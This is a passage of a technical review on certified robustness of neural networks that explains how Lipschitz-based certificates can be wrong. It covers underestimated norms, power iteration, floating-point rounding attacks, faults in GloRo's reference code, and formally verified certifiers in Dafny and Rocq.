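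Let v be the vector of 768 numbers that enters the changed layer. The network maps v to the class scores through a matrix W, an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, and a second matrix W_c. The l2 Lipschitz constant of this map is therefore at most L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖, and Hsu and colleagues certify a radius of margin/(2L) around v. A radius of margin/(√2 · L), which is 41% larger, would also be valid.

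| Task | Model | Corrected sentences | Median certified radius around v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DistilBERT | 108 | 0.211 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 105 | 0.016 |
| Entailment | DistilBERT | 47 | 0.305 |
| Entailment | BERT | 50 | 0.028 |

Hsu and colleagues attribute BERT's smaller radii to the larger weight changes it needed. But BERT's layer had a spectral norm of 13.4 before any change, compared with 1.5 or less in DistilBERT, and that gap probably accounts for much of the difference in radii.

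They also added random changes to v and found that the prediction first flipped at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the sentences are much more robust than the certificate guarantees. But v has 768 entries, so a typical random step moves a linear score only about 1/28 as far as a step of the same length in the worst direction. The factor of 25 could come largely from testing random directions instead of the worst one, although the much larger factors for BERT suggest that the bound is loose.

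These radii do not certify the input text, because all the attention layers come before v and the certificate does not limit how far v moves when someone changes a word. If the part of the network before v had a known Lipschitz constant K with respect to the token vectors, dividing the radius by K would give a radius for those vectors. For DistilBERT on the sentiment task, K = 1,000 would reduce the median radius from 0.211 to 0.0002. Without a finite K, replacing one word with a synonym could move v outside the certified region.

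The results on altered text are empirical and much weaker than one might expect from the guarantee for v. After the correction, DistilBERT's average accuracy on new adversarial sentences in the sentiment task rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 91.4%.

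## When can a computed certificate be wrong?

A certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so a constant that is 10% too small gives a radius that is 11% too large. The error can come from an incorrect theorem, an underestimated norm, a layer that runs differently from the one analysed, or floating-point rounding. Because most bounds are loose, an inflated radius may still be smaller than the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. The certificate is then correct, but the calculation does not prove it.

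### Incorrect constants and mixed norms

The incorrect l2 constant of 1/4 for softmax, which Nair corrected to 1/2, shows how looseness can hide a mistake. For a two-class network whose logits have an l2 constant of 1, using 1/4 instead of 1/2 doubles every radius computed from the probabilities. The table compares both radii with the true distance for a network whose logits approach a tie as fast as their constant allows.

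| Logit margin | Radius with 1/2 | Radius with 1/4 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 2.73 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 2.81 | 4.24 |

For this network, the wrong constant gives a false radius at every margin below about 3.8 and a correct one above it. Attacking only confident predictions would therefore miss the error.

Mixing up norms can cause a larger error. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l-infinity change of 0.141 can have an l2 length of 7.8, so reporting an l2 radius of 0.141 as an l-infinity radius could overstate the certified radius by a factor of 55.

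The remedy is to check the proof and state the norm for both inputs and outputs. A numerical search can also show that a constant is too small, but it can't prove that a constant is correct.

### Norms estimated from below

Stopping power iteration early gives a constant that is too small. Suppose a classifier multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 1 and uses the results as class scores. Its weight matrix is diagonal, with spectral norm 2. At the input (1, 1), the margin is 1 and the nearest tie is at (0.6, 1.2), 0.447 away. The table shows the radius when power iteration starts from (0.1, 0.995), which lies almost entirely along the weaker direction.

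| Method | Computed constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, starting vector only | 1.015 | 0.697 |
| Power iteration, 1 round | 1.191 | 0.594 |
| Power iteration, 2 rounds | 1.779 | 0.398 |
| Power iteration, 3 rounds | 1.982 | 0.357 |
| Exact norm | 2 | 0.354 |
| Gram iteration, 2 repetitions | 2.001 | 0.353 |
| Gram iteration, 1 repetition | 2.031 | 0.348 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.236 | 0.316 |

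The first two radii are false because they exceed 0.447. After two rounds, the constant is still too small, but the certificate has enough slack that the radius is valid anyway. Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced, gives a valid radius after any number of iterations.

A random starting vector in two dimensions is this bad only about 6% of the time. But in a layer with 65,536 inputs, a random unit vector's component in any one direction is typically about 0.004.

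Prach (2025), in *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, worked out how long the underestimate can last. Prach's example is a diagonal matrix with one entry of 1 and d − 1 entries of 1 − δ. Starting from a vector with equal entries, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue after k rounds is

1 − δ · q/(1 + q), where q = (d − 1)(1 − δ)^(2k).

The estimate stays close to 1 − δ while q is large, and q takes about ln(d − 1)/(2δ) rounds to fall to 1. A smaller δ makes the error smaller, but the error lasts for more rounds. The errors also multiply across the layers of a deep network. If each of 27 layers has a constant that is 1% too small, the certified radius is 31% too large.

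For a network of 27 layers with 65,536 inputs each, Prach calculates that guaranteeing the Lipschitz constant to within 10% takes at least 1,000 rounds per layer, and guaranteeing it to within 1% takes at least 10,000. Simulations with random starting vectors gave consistent results. The formula gives the error in an eigenvalue, which for a layer is the square of the spectral norm. The relative error in the norm is about half as large, so roughly half as many rounds would be enough.

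Prach does not recompute any published results, but warns that some may overstate robustness because many methods run far fewer rounds of power iteration. The example matrices are also deliberately difficult, though Prach suspects that training produces similar ones, since it can reward weights when power iteration underestimates their norm. Starting from a new random vector is therefore safer for the final certificate than reusing the one from training.

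Prach also proves a limit on the error, which can turn the estimate into an upper bound. If the starting vector has length 1 and a component of at least T in the strongest direction, the relative error after k rounds is at most (1 + ln(1/T² − 1))/(2k). With 65,536 inputs, a random vector of length 1 has about a 99.9% chance of meeting this condition with T = 0.000005. If it does, the eigenvalue estimate is at most 1.3% too low after 1,000 rounds. Raising the estimate to allow for this error therefore gives an upper bound that holds with about 99.9% probability.

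Constants estimated by sampling gradients can also be too small. CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, computes gradients at many random points near an image and extrapolates from the largest ones to a local Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the resulting radius can be too large if the network masks its gradients, so that they reveal little about the effect of larger changes. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels, its output changes only in jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated radius is infinite.

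*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax can't hide the gradients, and that its random points are likely to escape a small masked region, but it accepts that non-differentiable layers remain a concern. However, a high chance of sampling the steep part doesn't prove a bound, and the chance can be low. If a steep strip fills 0.01% of the region, 1,000 random points miss it about 90% of the time. Sampled constants cannot certify a radius because, as Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," but they can help compare networks or disprove a claimed bound.

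### When the layer that runs differs from the one analysed

A certificate can be wrong if its Lipschitz constant was calculated correctly but for a slightly different layer. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and a signal of length 3, using the circular-padding constant for a zero-padded layer makes the certified radius 14% too large. Analysing the enlarged signal, as described earlier, avoids this error.

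Some mismatches only make the bound looser. Hu and colleagues note that their theorem on distance-preserving convolutions does not hold under zero padding. A shift with zero padding drops some pixels at one edge and fills the opposite edge with zeros. This can reduce distances but not increase them, so the shift's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

Orthogonal layers are often only approximately orthogonal, which can invalidate the certificate if they lengthen vectors. In LipNeXt's truncated weight updates, stopping after the quadratic term slightly lengthens vectors, while stopping after the cubic or fourth-order term slightly shortens them, so only the quadratic version can push the Lipschitz constant above 1. If 10,000 quadratic steps all had the largest possible error in the same direction, the weight matrix would have a norm of about 1.002, and a product of 64 such matrices could reach 1.13.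 LipNeXt prevents this build-up by regularly resetting the singular values.

The deel-lip software library for 1-Lipschitz networks runs at most 10 rounds of power iteration and 15 Björck steps by default, according to the documentation for its *deel.lip.normalizers module*. Ten rounds may leave the norm of the rescaled weights above 1. But the Björck step described earlier turns any singular value between 0 and 2 into one of at most 1, so in exact arithmetic one step brings the norm to at most 1 even if power iteration understated it by almost half. Stopping after 15 steps can leave small singular values below 1, which only loosens the bound. For convolutions, the library applies these steps to the reshaped kernel, whose norm can be well below the layer's Lipschitz constant, so the certificate also depends on a separate adjustment factor.

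The number format can change the Lipschitz constant too. Storing an orthogonal 1,024-by-1,024 matrix in 16-bit floating point (float16) changes each entry by up to about one part in 2,048. In the worst case this raises the spectral norm by 1.6%, although rounding errors usually point in many directions and raise it far less. The remedy is to compute an upper bound after training for the layer as it will run, with its stored weights, padding and image size.

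### Rounding in the certifier

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, to about 7 significant digits in the common float32 format and about 16 in float64. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that attackers can exploit these rounding errors. The attack finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, moves the input that way to the edge of the computed radius, and tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the prediction.

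The first attacks were on linear classifiers, where the certified radius should equal the exact distance to the decision boundary. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded about half the time when standard software measured the length of the perturbation. But that software can round the length down. With a guaranteed upper bound on the length, the success rate fell to about 5%. On linear classifiers trained to distinguish two handwritten digits, the highest success rates were 23% with the standard measurement and 0.16% with the upper bound.

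Jin and colleagues also tested a verifier based on mixed-integer programming on a small neural network. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 test images, measured the distance from each image to its adversarial example with standard software, and ran the verifier with the radius set to exactly that distance. It wrongly certified 1,531 of the images, or 16%. This shows that verifiers can fail when an adversarial example lies at the boundary of the certified region, but it doesn't measure how often certificates are false at ordinary test radii. Jin and colleagues' attack on randomized smoothing succeeded up to 21% of the time, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

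Subtracting a small safety amount from each radius does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the size and number of the values involved. In an extreme example with inputs in the billions, the computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The certifier then reports the lower bound on the radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

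### A formally verified certifier

Programming mistakes can cause much larger errors than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the reference code for GloRo, a training method that adds an extra class for uncertified predictions.

One fault is in power iteration, where the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid division by zero. If the weights are very small, the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹ and shrinks in every round instead of returning to length 1. The estimated norm is then too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returns about 0.0000094.

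Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network that was 98.45% accurate. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last one. These changes roughly cancel, so the network was no more robust than before, but the computed constants became far too small. GloRo's code then reported a CRA of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified test images out of 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

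Another fault is that the code leaves out every class tied for the top score when it selects rivals to the top class. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining fault comes from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies every prediction at any radius.

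Tobler and colleagues reported the first two faults to GloRo's developers but mention no reply. They consider the code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for the finished network.

They wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a written specification for all inputs. They proved that:

- Gram iteration returns an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm.
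- The program combines these norms into a valid Lipschitz bound for the difference between any two class scores.
- It certifies a prediction only if the top class leads every rival by more than that bound times the radius.

The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts them to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error.

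The proof takes a few standard results as given, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and assumes that the network itself computes in exact real arithmetic.

On normally trained networks, the sound bounds reduce CRA only slightly. It was 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, which is 0.01 and 0.22 points below the figures from GloRo's code. The constants have to be computed only once per network, which took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The restriction to simple networks is a bigger drawback, since the CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of only 57.7%.

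### Rounding in the network

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests the assumption that the network calculates exactly. A network that runs in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can round to outputs that are a fixed distance apart. Murray found false certificates from the Dafny program for all three image networks tested. The false certificates had radii of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in float32, but up to 0.009 in float16. At the standard test radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates in float32.

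An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors matter at the standard radii. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then chose output biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the computed scores lose much of their finer detail.

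The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial images within that radius for 24 of them. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search may have missed others.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. For every rival class, the computed lead must exceed

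L · ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that difference at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The certifier computes these bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the existing error by about its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

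The table shows CRA for four float32 networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each image through the network in float64 and used the results to tighten the error bounds. Fashion MNIST contains images of clothing, and the version of EMNIST used here contains handwritten characters in 62 classes.

| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 run |
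|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 but only 35 times on EMNIST. The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. In float16, the error bounds are so large that the method certifies nothing.

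Murray also sped up the norm computation by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, while the exact version took 19 hours on an older laptop. The two norm bounds agreed to about ten digits.

Murray checked the theory with the Rocq proof assistant but did not formally verify the Python program that applies it. The program's exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on the three image networks. The guarantee also requires the network to follow the assumed rounding rules. The machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a separate program. The paper extends the theory to cover this behaviour, but Murray has not checked the extension in Rocq.
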